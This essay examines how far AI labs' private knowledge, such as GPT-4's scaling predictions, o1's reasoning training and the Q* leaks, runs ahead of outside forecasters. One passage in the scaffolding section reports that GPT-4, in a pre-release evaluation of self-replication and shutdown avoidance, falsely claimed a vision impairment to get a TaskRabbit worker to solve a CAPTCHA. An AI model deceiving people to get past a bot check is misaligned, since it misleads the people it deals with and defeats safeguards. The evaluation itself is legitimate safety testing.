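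Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun*, a reprint of his essay of March 2023, he recalls challenging them in mid-2022 to build an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students, without training for it specifically. He chose biology because he thought the exam required critical thinking, and expected the challenge to take two or three years. That September he watched the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. (Business Insider dates the demonstration to August, going by a later podcast.)

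Gates was better connected than almost any survey respondent, but still expected progress to take several times longer than it did. Some of his error came from lacking private information. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August, so the run was probably under way when he set the challenge, and he may not have known how far along it was. But customers could already use early models from the previous generation, GPT-3.5, in mid-2022. OpenAI later tested GPT-3.5 on the same exam, and it scored 4 out of 5, where 3 normally counts as a pass. OpenAI does not specify which version it tested, so the early models may have been a little weaker, but trying one on a practice paper would probably have shortened Gates's estimate.

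GPT-4 improved much more on some tests than others:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam for US lawyers (simulated) | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Advanced Placement calculus (BC) | 1 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Advanced Placement English language | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| Codeforces programming contests | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
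| Hard Leetcode programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

Someone who had only heard that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor might have forecast its bar exam score well and its programming contest results badly. They would have needed to see the scores to forecast both well. The versions that staff and testers used in 2022 were also weaker in some respects than the one OpenAI released, which could take in longer texts, for example, and was better at solving problems.

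### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI's staff could forecast some of GPT-4's results even before they had finished training it. They started with its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They trained much smaller models in the same way, the largest of which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted this curve to their losses:

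L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and c is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at any of its early results, the researchers used the curve to predict its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

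A loss figure doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, so they also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The researchers found roughly this relationship, where the bar stands for an average over a group of problems:

−(average of log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

Both α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. In an invented example, a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, so the negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is about 2.3. If this number halves with every tenfold increase in computing power across the smaller models, a thousandfold increase should halve it three times, to about 0.29, which corresponds to a pass rate of 75%. The researchers can therefore predict that the large model will usually solve a problem that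 the small model usually gets wrong.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval coding problems using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

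Outsiders knew the general approach, since researchers had published power laws for loss in 2017 and 2020, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts in its introduction. But they had no set of small models trained the way GPT-4 was, and they didn't know how much computing power OpenAI was using. Even when OpenAI released GPT-4, it didn't disclose the model's size or training compute. Outsiders could draw a trend through published scores, but those came from labs with different data and training methods, so the trend would be much less precise than one based on models trained like GPT-4.

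Even with access to the small models, staff could not have predicted everything. Earlier models had got worse with size on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew when making it. GPT-4 reversed that trend and did well, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have got the direction of change wrong.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as to the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if each of three wrong answers has 20%, but gets it wrong if one of them has 50%. Knowing how the right answer's probability changes with scale is therefore not enough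 to predict the score. OpenAI did not claim to have predicted GPT-4's exam or MMLU scores in advance, and its staff may have learned them only by testing the finished model.

### The Chinchilla claim

If Buck is right that OpenAI and Anthropic staff knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in March 2022, that is another example of knowledge that stayed inside the labs. He thinks knowing them earlier would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.

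In 2020, OpenAI advised labs to use most of any increase in their computing budget for a bigger model and the rest for more training data. With ten times the budget, a lab would make the model about 5.5 times as big and use about 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind later found that model size and data should each grow by about 3.2 times. It tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same computing budget as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on far more data and scored about seven points higher on MMLU. A forecaster who had known this in 2021 could have expected a gain of several points from better use of the same hardware, on top of any gain from bigger budgets.

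The evidence that other labs knew is thin. Buck devotes one sentence to it and gives no names, dates or documents. He has good contacts at the labs, but doesn't explain how he learned it. Later in the same post he lists the Chinchilla laws among secrets that *one* company had, which doesn't fit well with the earlier sentence. GPT-4 doesn't show whether OpenAI knew, either. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much data it used, and the model finished training five months after DeepMind's paper, so even a Chinchilla-style balance of size and data wouldn't prove that OpenAI knew before the paper.

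It's also unclear whether staff who "knew" had a fitted formula or only suspected that their models needed more data. DeepMind itself had trouble with the exact numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that one of its three estimation methods disagreed with the other two. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The broad finding has held up, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* calls it a durable guide. Knowing that finding early would have been enough for a forecast. Buck's claim is plausible, since several labs were studying the same problem with similar tools, but on this evidence it is only well-informed hearsay.

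### Scaffolding

Anyone with API access can build scaffolding, so outsiders should be at less of a disadvantage with it. Results on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, support this. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67.0%. But in July 2022, a month before GPT-4 finished training, researchers published a score of 65.8% using a GPT-3.5 model and a method called CodeT, in which the model writes both solutions and tests, and software picks a solution that agrees with the tests. The GPT-3.5 versions may have differed, but outsiders had used scaffolding to get an older model close to GPT-4's score.

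Some pre-release tests of GPT-4 also used scaffolding. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether the model could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. In one test, it claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The Center concluded that the model was ineffective at replicating on its own, but it had not tested the final version or one with extra training for the task.

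Another tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the chemistry literature, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking what suppliers sold. With these tools, GPT-4 found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. It repeated a cycle of thought, action and observation, much like ReAct, a method that researchers at Princeton and Google had published in October 2022.

Outsiders soon built something similar. On 30 March 2023, 16 days after GPT-4's launch, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which also ran GPT-4 in a loop with tools and memory. It attracted huge interest but often got stuck, which broadly fits what the Center had found. The scaffold was easy to copy, and the early testers' advantage over Richards was access to the model before its release.

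| Scaffolding | WebGPT | Loop around GPT-4 | AlphaEvolve | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea published | Human feedback, 2017–2020 | ReAct, October 2022 | FunSearch, December 2023 | Open-source coding agents, by 2024 |
| Internal result or use | 2021 | After August 2022 | By about May 2024 | From September 2024 |
| First outsiders to know | Readers of the draft, 2021 | The Alignment Research Center | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
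| Announcement | December 2021 | 14 March 2023 | 14 May 2025 | 24 February 2025 |
| General access | OpenAI did not release it | Auto-GPT, 30 March 2023 | Not at launch | 22 May 2025 |

Some scaffolds need more than API access. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search and read web pages before answering a question. An outsider could have written the browsing software, but few could have trained GPT-3 to use it, as OpenAI did with human demonstrations and comparisons. Some well-connected people outside OpenAI did know about the work before the public did. The acknowledgements thank several outsiders for comments on drafts, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, and the researchers Owain Evans and Carl Shulman.

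AlphaEvolve is the strongest counterexample. Google DeepMind built it around its Gemini models, which propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each new version, and the best ones go into the next round. When Google announced the system in May 2025, it disclosed that its data centres had been running a scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve for over a year, and that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. The basic idea had been public since December 2023, when DeepMind published an earlier system, FunSearch. Soon after the announcement, outside developers released imitations such as OpenEvolve. So outsiders could probably have built a version earlier, but they could not have measured its value to Google without access to Google's data centres.

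Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets the company's models read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Its creator, Boris Cherny, has said he built the first prototype in September 2024, and Anthropic's engineers were using the tool before its public preview in February 2025. Outsiders had comparable open-source tools by then. But for about five months, Anthropic's staff could see how much their colleagues relied on Claude Code for real work, which is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score.

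Outsiders who can pay for the experiments are at little disadvantage with scaffolds built around models already on sale. The labs have a real advantage when the scaffold needs an unreleased model or special training, or when the evidence comes from using the scaffold inside the company.

### From knowing to forecasting

These histories show that somebody knew something by a certain date, but not that an outsider with the same knowledge would have made a better forecast. Showing that would require a forecast made while the result was hidden, on a question the result would have helped answer. Gates comes closest, but his estimate of two or three years is a recollection published after the event, and nobody gave him GPT-4's training results and asked for a second estimate.

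Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the launch's timing and publicity would affect the race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing GPT-4 more quietly would slow that race. The published account doesn't report any test in which they forecast GPT-4's benchmark scores, first with public information only and then with the small-model results. Forecasting tournaments that included questions on benchmarks while GPT-4 was unreleased are more useful, because they recorded what outsiders expected at the time.

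RLHF, GPT-4 and AlphaEvolve are also all successes, but labs keep disappointing results to themselves too. For example, Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not, by itself, produce massive gains in capability. An outsider who was counting on those gains would have lowered their forecast on hearing this.

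## Reasoning models: from internal result to public release

About ten months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, its researchers had convincing evidence that such models worked. Outsiders forecasting GPT-4 could at least extend a public trend in model size, but o1 came from a different kind of training, and hardly anyone outside the company had seen its results. Most of the ideas behind o1 were public, however, and OpenAI had published several of them.

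### The published ideas

A language model can write a chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before it gives its answer. In 2021 OpenAI published a way to get better results from this on grade-school math problems. According to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project*, a model wrote 100 answers to each problem, a second model called a verifier rated them, and the system returned the highest-rated answer. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger working alone. It was therefore public knowledge in 2021 that extra computation while answering can make up for a smaller model.

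In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method for training a model on its own reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning on many questions. The researchers trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, then repeated the process with the improved model.

In May 2023 OpenAI returned to verifiers in "Let's Verify Step by Step", which used MATH, a harder set of problems. People marked individual steps of the model's solutions as right or wrong. A verifier trained on those marks was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. The paper's lead author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1.

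By mid-2023, outsiders knew that a model can get better answers by making many attempts, and that it can learn from the attempts that succeed, but not what would happen if a lab combined the two through reinforcement learning on a very large scale. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explained the appeal of doing so in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). People seldom publish the thinking that led to their conclusions, so the public text that a model learns to imitate contains few examples of that thinking. OpenAI wanted the model to discover useful ways of thinking for itself.

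### How the training works

OpenAI has not published o1's training algorithm, but the textbook version of this kind of training is fairly simple. It needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known numerical answer. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought. A program gives an attempt a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

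average of (R − b) × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here b is the average reward on that problem, and p(attempt) is the probability that the model writes exactly that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that most quickly raises the quantity after it. Attempts that did better than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

If two attempts out of eight are right, b is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will produce at least one success in fewer than 1% of batches of eight, while one that solves it a quarter of the time will do so in 90%.

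This is one reason the method needs a fairly capable model to start with. Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, makes a similar point in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He thinks reasoning models could have arrived somewhat earlier, but that the same approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. An outsider who had the right idea in 2021 would still have had to guess when models would be good enough for it.

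A model can learn to write longer chains of thought without being told to. Attempts in which the model writes that a step looks wrong, goes back and tries another route are more likely to end in a correct answer, so training makes them more common. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, reports that the model learned to correct mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, described o1 as using chains of thought during both training and use.

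The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the computing power used in training in one chart and with the computing power used to answer in the other. Both charts plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount, so further gains soon require much more of it.

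A model can use more computing power on an answer by writing a longer chain of thought or by making more attempts. With one attempt per question, o1 got 74% on AIME. It got 83% when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when they ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function. This ranking method closely resembles how verifiers were used in 2021.

OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, near the middle of the human contestants. It would have averaged 156 points if the 50 submissions had been chosen at random from the solutions it generated. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above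 the gold medal threshold.

### What o1 scored

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and compared it with GPT-4o, its main model at the time:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
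| Codeforces programming contests | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, but not the full model, so outsiders could read about the full model's performance before they could check it.

The AIME figures suggest that outsiders could not have found this gain by experimenting with public models. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, which left it far below o1. In 2022, outside researchers had used scaffolding, a similar technique, to bring GPT-3.5 almost level with GPT-4 on a coding benchmark. Brown recalls that developers were building complicated systems that called models like GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models made many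 of those systems unnecessary, and sometimes did better without them.

The gains were also uneven. Human judges much preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but didn't prefer them for some writing tasks. Metz (2024) reported in Bloomberg on launch day that the new model couldn't browse the web or accept uploaded files and images. Its scores on ARC-AGI were modest. Someone who had seen o1's mathematics results in advance could have forecast AIME scores very well and still been wrong about other benchmarks.

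### When OpenAI's researchers became convinced

McGrew traces the work back to 2020. He says that once OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the roadmap was fairly obvious to those involved: train bigger models, add images and eventually the ability to use a computer, and experiment with more computation at answer time. The company began serious work on reasoning in 2021. By his account, staff knew the general direction three or four years before the public saw a reasoning model.

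Brown was still an outsider in 2021. He had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, and had found that letting a program think before it acted helped as much as making the model at least 1,000 times bigger. Late that year, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked him when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown said it was quite far away, because language models had no general way to reason and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that the models needed one but thought finding it might not be that hard.

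When Brown made his forecast, he didn't know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem, with some success. Sutskever's confidence was a strong hint, but Brown doesn't say that it changed his mind at the time. Brown now says he was wrong about how long it would take. He underestimated progress even though he was one of the people best placed to judge this exact technique.

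After he joined OpenAI, Brown and his colleagues discussed how to make a language model recognise its mistakes and try something else. Eventually they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and found that the behaviour they wanted emerged without being built in. Brown told Latent Space that he saw conclusive signs of success around October or November 2023. (Press reports about an OpenAI project called Q* began at about the same time.)

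Other members of the team describe their doubts in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman, who had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models' mathematics, at first had less faith in the approach than Brown did. He changed his mind when a model trained with the new method beat all the team's specialised systems on their mathematics tests. He also read its chains of thought and saw it stop, write that something was wrong and take a step back, which he had not expected from a model that produces text one piece at a time. Akkaya had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, which she then thought was the way forward, and says the promise of reasoning was not obvious to her for a long time.

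OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the results of late 2023 meant. Some researchers had been interested in reinforcement learning mainly as a way to get more out of limited data, and had not been thinking about computation at answer time. Others doubted that the gains would carry over to other kinds of problems. OpenAI was also short of computing power, so giving more to reasoning meant taking it from other projects, which made some people unhappy. Before the launch, staff debated whether users would be disappointed that o1 wasn't better at everything, and Brown wondered whether people would see the importance of the scaling charts.

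Success has probably biased these recollections. The speakers are people whose project worked, and most of them were talking to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that OpenAI's chief executive had pitched in 2021. Researchers who were equally sure of a method that failed don't get interviewed about it. McGrew's roadmap may look clearer now than it did in 2020, because people tend to remember the items that came true. Brown says that much of the research on the way to o1 didn't work. Lightman and Akkaya's admissions of doubt are more convincing, since the two had little to gain by inventing them. Dated internal documents would settle much of this. Brown says he has read Sutskever's documents from 2021 and 2022 and that they showed a clear vision of what was needed, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

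### The colleague who left

Brown also told Latent Space about someone who left OpenAI for a competing lab after the discovery but before the o1 announcement. This person had thought OpenAI was making too much of the new models. When o1 came out, their coworkers at the other lab immediately saw it as a big deal, and the lab redirected its whole research agenda towards reasoning. The former OpenAI employee began to think o1 might be important only after seeing this reaction.

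If the story is accurate, someone who knew about an important unpublished result underrated it for months. A forecaster who also knew about the result and shared that person's opinion of it would have gained nothing from knowing. That forecaster's miss would have been an error of judgment, even though outsiders who missed the same development lacked the facts.

It also suggests that the rival lab had not understood how well the method worked, even though it had just hired someone who knew about it. The new employee may have kept OpenAI's secret or not thought it worth passing on. Buck heard that OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed other companies already had the method, which is compatible with this.

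The story is second-hand, with no names or dates, and it makes Brown look good because he had believed in the approach. The rival's staff may also have seen better evidence than their new colleague had, since they read the finished model's scores and the scaling charts, while someone who left OpenAI early in 2024 might have seen only promising early results.

The speed of the response is still informative. McGrew says that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but that it spread to Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek within a few months. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how to reproduce o1, and the company hid the model's raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Perhaps the rivals had been closer than OpenAI knew and only needed to increase their efforts. Or perhaps the most valuable part of the secret was that the method worked,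 which OpenAI revealed by launching o1.

### From o1 to o3

Outsiders were in a better position to anticipate o3. From September 2024 they knew that reinforcement learning had worked, that o1's accuracy was still rising with more computing power, and that OpenAI planned to release improved versions. They did not know how much further OpenAI had already progressed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, published at o3's general release, the company used about ten times as much computing power for both training and reasoning at answer time, and performance kept improving.

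McGrew says that staff already wanted the model to use tools in its chain of thought while they were training o1. This was difficult to build, so o1-preview came out without it and o3 had it. He calls the idea pretty obvious, and an outsider who had used ChatGPT's web search could have thought of it. A well-informed outsider in the autumn of 2024 could therefore have predicted a stronger reasoning model with tools, though the size of the improvement and the release date were harder to guess.

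OpenAI announced o3's scores on 20 December 2024, just over three months after o1, and released the model in April 2025. It has not said when staff first saw those scores, so how long they knew before the announcement is unknown. The forecasters who underestimated FrontierMath scores in early December may have been only days or weeks behind OpenAI's staff.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the researchers' posts. The model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet or other tools. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points. Alexander Wei, who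 led the work, wrote that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

In an often-cited remark from his post, Brown wrote that staff at a frontier lab "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". He then said this result was an exception. It was brand new, relied on recently developed techniques, and had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

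The rest of the record supports him. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei says the ideas started coming together about six months before the interview, and the final push for the Olympiad lasted only a couple of months. The core team had three people. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans* describes the effort as a long bet that began a few months before the contest.

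The technical problem was how to reward the model when a computer can't easily check its answer. A computer can easily check an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, but an Olympiad proof runs to pages and can take an expert hours to grade. Wei had an idea for training on hard-to-check tasks, and some colleagues were sceptical but thought he should be free to pursue it. Early tests showed progress on such tasks. The team also let the model think for hours and ran more computation in parallel. The team has not disclosed the details.

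People inside the company still disagreed about the odds. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet another OpenAI researcher that the model would win gold. The researcher said there was really no chance, and would have accepted odds that implied a probability below one third, but declined because betting against colleagues would be bad for morale. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, says the model still needed to improve quite a bit a month or two before the contest. When Wei joined the company, he thought gold in 2025 was very unlikely. By the time of the contest, he thought they had a strong chance, though it was far from certain.

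Nobody could have known the score before the contest, because the problems were new. OpenAI's team waited until the students had finished and the organisers had posted the problems, at around one in the morning, and then gave them to the model. Three former medallists graded each proof for OpenAI. News of the result was public by 19 July, so the result was private for a matter of days. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted that nobody had independently confirmed it.

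Willison reports that Google DeepMind also achieved gold at the same contest, and that the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its work. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had delayed its announcement because the organisers had asked labs to wait for independent checks and let the students receive their recognition. The year before, DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level but took up to three days on some problems. Two labs had therefore achieved a result that at least some of OpenAI's own staff had thought unlikely.

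### Which knowledge was private

| | o1 | o3 | Olympiad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea published | Mostly 2021–2023 | September 2024, with o1 | Only in outline, July 2025 |
| Result known inside OpenAI | First convincing results, October–November 2023 | Not disclosed | July 2025 |
| First outsiders known to have seen it | US officials, summer 2024 | ARC-AGI's testers, by December 2024 | Graders hired by OpenAI |
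| Announcement | 12 September 2024 | 20 December 2024 | By 19 July 2025 |
| General access | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | April 2025 | Not for several months, according to OpenAI |

The general idea behind o1 was public, but OpenAI kept its exact method secret even after the launch. If Brown has the dates right, the evidence that the method worked stayed private for ten or eleven months. The announced scores were probably private for less time, because OpenAI continued to improve the method after the first convincing results. A forecaster who learned of those results in November 2023 would have had good reason to expect large gains in mathematics, but could not have inferred the 74% score on AIME from them.

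OpenAI's commitment to the method was also private. Brown says the company recognised the importance of the early results and invested heavily in scaling them up. He doesn't say when it decided to do this, so outsiders may have been unaware of the decision for up to the same ten or eleven months. Knowing about it would have been valuable. Researchers who had seen the results still disagreed about what they meant, but a large shift of computing power towards reasoning would have shown what the company's leaders believed. OpenAI has not said when it chose the launch date.

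By December 2024, most of this knowledge was public. Forecasters knew that reasoning models worked and that OpenAI was scaling them. The main things they didn't know were the size and date of the next improvement. In the Olympiad case, the new technique was private for about six months. An outsider who heard about it in May 2025 would have had better grounds for expecting gold, but would still have had to decide whether to believe Brown or the colleague who wouldn't take his bet.

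## Leaks, hints and executive statements as evidence for outsiders

Brown says OpenAI had conclusive signs in October or November 2023 that its reasoning method worked. On 22 November, the press began describing what seems to be the same research. So the project's existence was fully private for a few weeks, not ten months. But forecasters needed to know how well the method worked, and a leak can reveal a project without revealing that.

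### The Q* reports

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within a week. On 22 November, The Information reported that the company had made a breakthrough that would let it build far more powerful models. The project, called Q*, could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal about a discovery they believed could threaten humanity.

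The evidence for the letter is weak. In a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters said it had not seen a copy. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. Accounts also differ on what Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staff. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, cites a Reuters source who said Murati had acknowledged in a memo both the project and a letter. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that Murati had only told employees what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy.

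There is better evidence that the project existed. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he replied that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak"; BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* reproduces his full answer. Calling it a leak suggests that the story wasn't invented. Two people familiar with the work also confirmed to The Atlantic that Q* existed and that OpenAI had applied it to mathematics, but they doubted that it was such a great breakthrough. Outsiders therefore had conflicting accounts from anonymous insiders of how important Q* was.

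The reported result was nothing special in itself. Reuters' source said that Q* needed vast computing resources and performed at the level of grade-school students. OpenAI had already published a score of 92% for GPT-4 on a standard set of grade-school problems, though it had included similar problems in the model's training data. The researchers were presumably excited by how Q* solved the problems and how quickly it was improving, but the reports contained little about either.

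The most useful detail, which attracted less attention, was that Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021, according to The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting. The project would give a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer. This agrees with what McGrew and Brown later said about OpenAI's early work on reasoning. The main idea behind o1 was therefore in the press ten months before the launch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, was also reportedly working on getting Q* into products, which hinted at the company's commitment. But outsiders had no test scores or launch date.

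### What a careful outsider inferred

Soon after the reports, Understanding AI published a guess by a journalist with a master's degree in computer science and no inside sources. He started from OpenAI's papers on mathematics and from an October interview in which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said creative problem-solving requires a search through possibilities. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, worked this way. One neural network proposed promising moves, another judged who was ahead, and the program used both to explore thousands of continuations.

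He guessed that Q* was an attempt to add this kind of search to a language model, ideally with reinforcement learning. He treated OpenAI's hiring of Brown as an important clue. So did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote that Q* was probably an attempt at planning.

If Q* did become o1, much of this was right. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, Brown worked on it, and o1 did better when it used more computation to answer. But OpenAI's description of the model mentions a long chain of thought, not an AlphaGo-style search through a tree of alternatives.

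The journalist had considered an approach closer to o1's and dismissed it. He asked GPT-4 to seat 15 wedding guests at five tables so that nobody sat with a person they disliked. The model filled three tables and got stuck, because three of the remaining guests each needed a separate table and only two were left. He noted that GPT-4 could go back and try again by writing more text, but thought this wouldn't scale well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to go back and try again in much the same way, and this scaled far enough to raise the AIME score from 9% to 74%.

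He also thought that a general reasoner would have to learn from its failed attempts while working on a problem, and that this might need a new architecture. A long chain of thought solves part of this problem, because the failed attempts stay in the text where the model can use them. He thought Q* might be an important step towards general reasoning, but did not think it was the crucial breakthrough on the way to human-level AI.

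Prompted by a leak and working only from published papers, he identified most of the ingredients but not how well a simple combination of them worked.

### Strawberry and the rival labs

In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning in a project code-named Strawberry, previously called Q*. One source said that OpenAI had tested a model that scored over 90% on the MATH benchmark, but Reuters couldn't establish whether this model was Strawberry. In August, The Information reported that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry to US officials.

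The score above 90% on MATH that Reuters' source described was much more informative than anything in the Q* stories. GPT-4o had scored 60%, and o1 later scored 95%. About two months before o1's launch, a forecaster who believed the source could have predicted the MATH result quite well and guessed that scores on other mathematics tests would rise too. But the source was anonymous, and a lab can sometimes reach a high score on one benchmark by training specially for it.

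The rival labs had the most to gain from these reports but were slow to act on them. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck's colleague at Redwood Research, has also heard that OpenAI overestimated its rivals, though his account and Buck's may not be independent. Greenblatt was surprised that the secret held so well despite the public reporting. He thinks the other companies had little motivation to copy the work before the release because they weren't sure how important it was or how good the results were. Once o1 was out, their researchers could use it and judge for themselves.

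The rivals' inaction makes it harder to blame survey respondents for discounting the Q* stories. But a lab would have had to divert staff and computing power from other work to act on the rumour, while a forecaster only had to change a number. Even if rivals were right to do nothing about Q*, it would have been reasonable for a forecaster to raise the chance of a large gain in mathematics by several percentage points.

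### How much a hint is worth

How far a forecaster should move depends on how often such hints appear when there is nothing behind them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has an important unpublished method. Labs that have one drop public hints 90% of the time, and labs that don't have one drop similar hints 60% of the time, perhaps to attract investors and staff. After a hint, Bayes' rule gives

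P(method | hint) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The hint is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as probable if the method exists as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds that the method exists by this likelihood ratio raises them from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4. In the earlier benchmark example, where a hidden method raised the year's gain from 10 points to 50, the mean forecast would rise from 18 points to about 21.

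If a lab like this said nothing, the chance would fall to 0.02 / 0.34, or about 6%. Silence is more informative than a hint here because it is less common. If the lab always hinted, whatever it had, a hint would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the forecaster should stay at 20%.

Some of Altman's statements are close to this last case. When The Verge asked him about Q*, he said that OpenAI expected rapid progress to continue, and that it had been saying the same thing two weeks and a year earlier. Outsiders can't work out when a breakthrough happened from a statement that an executive makes every month.

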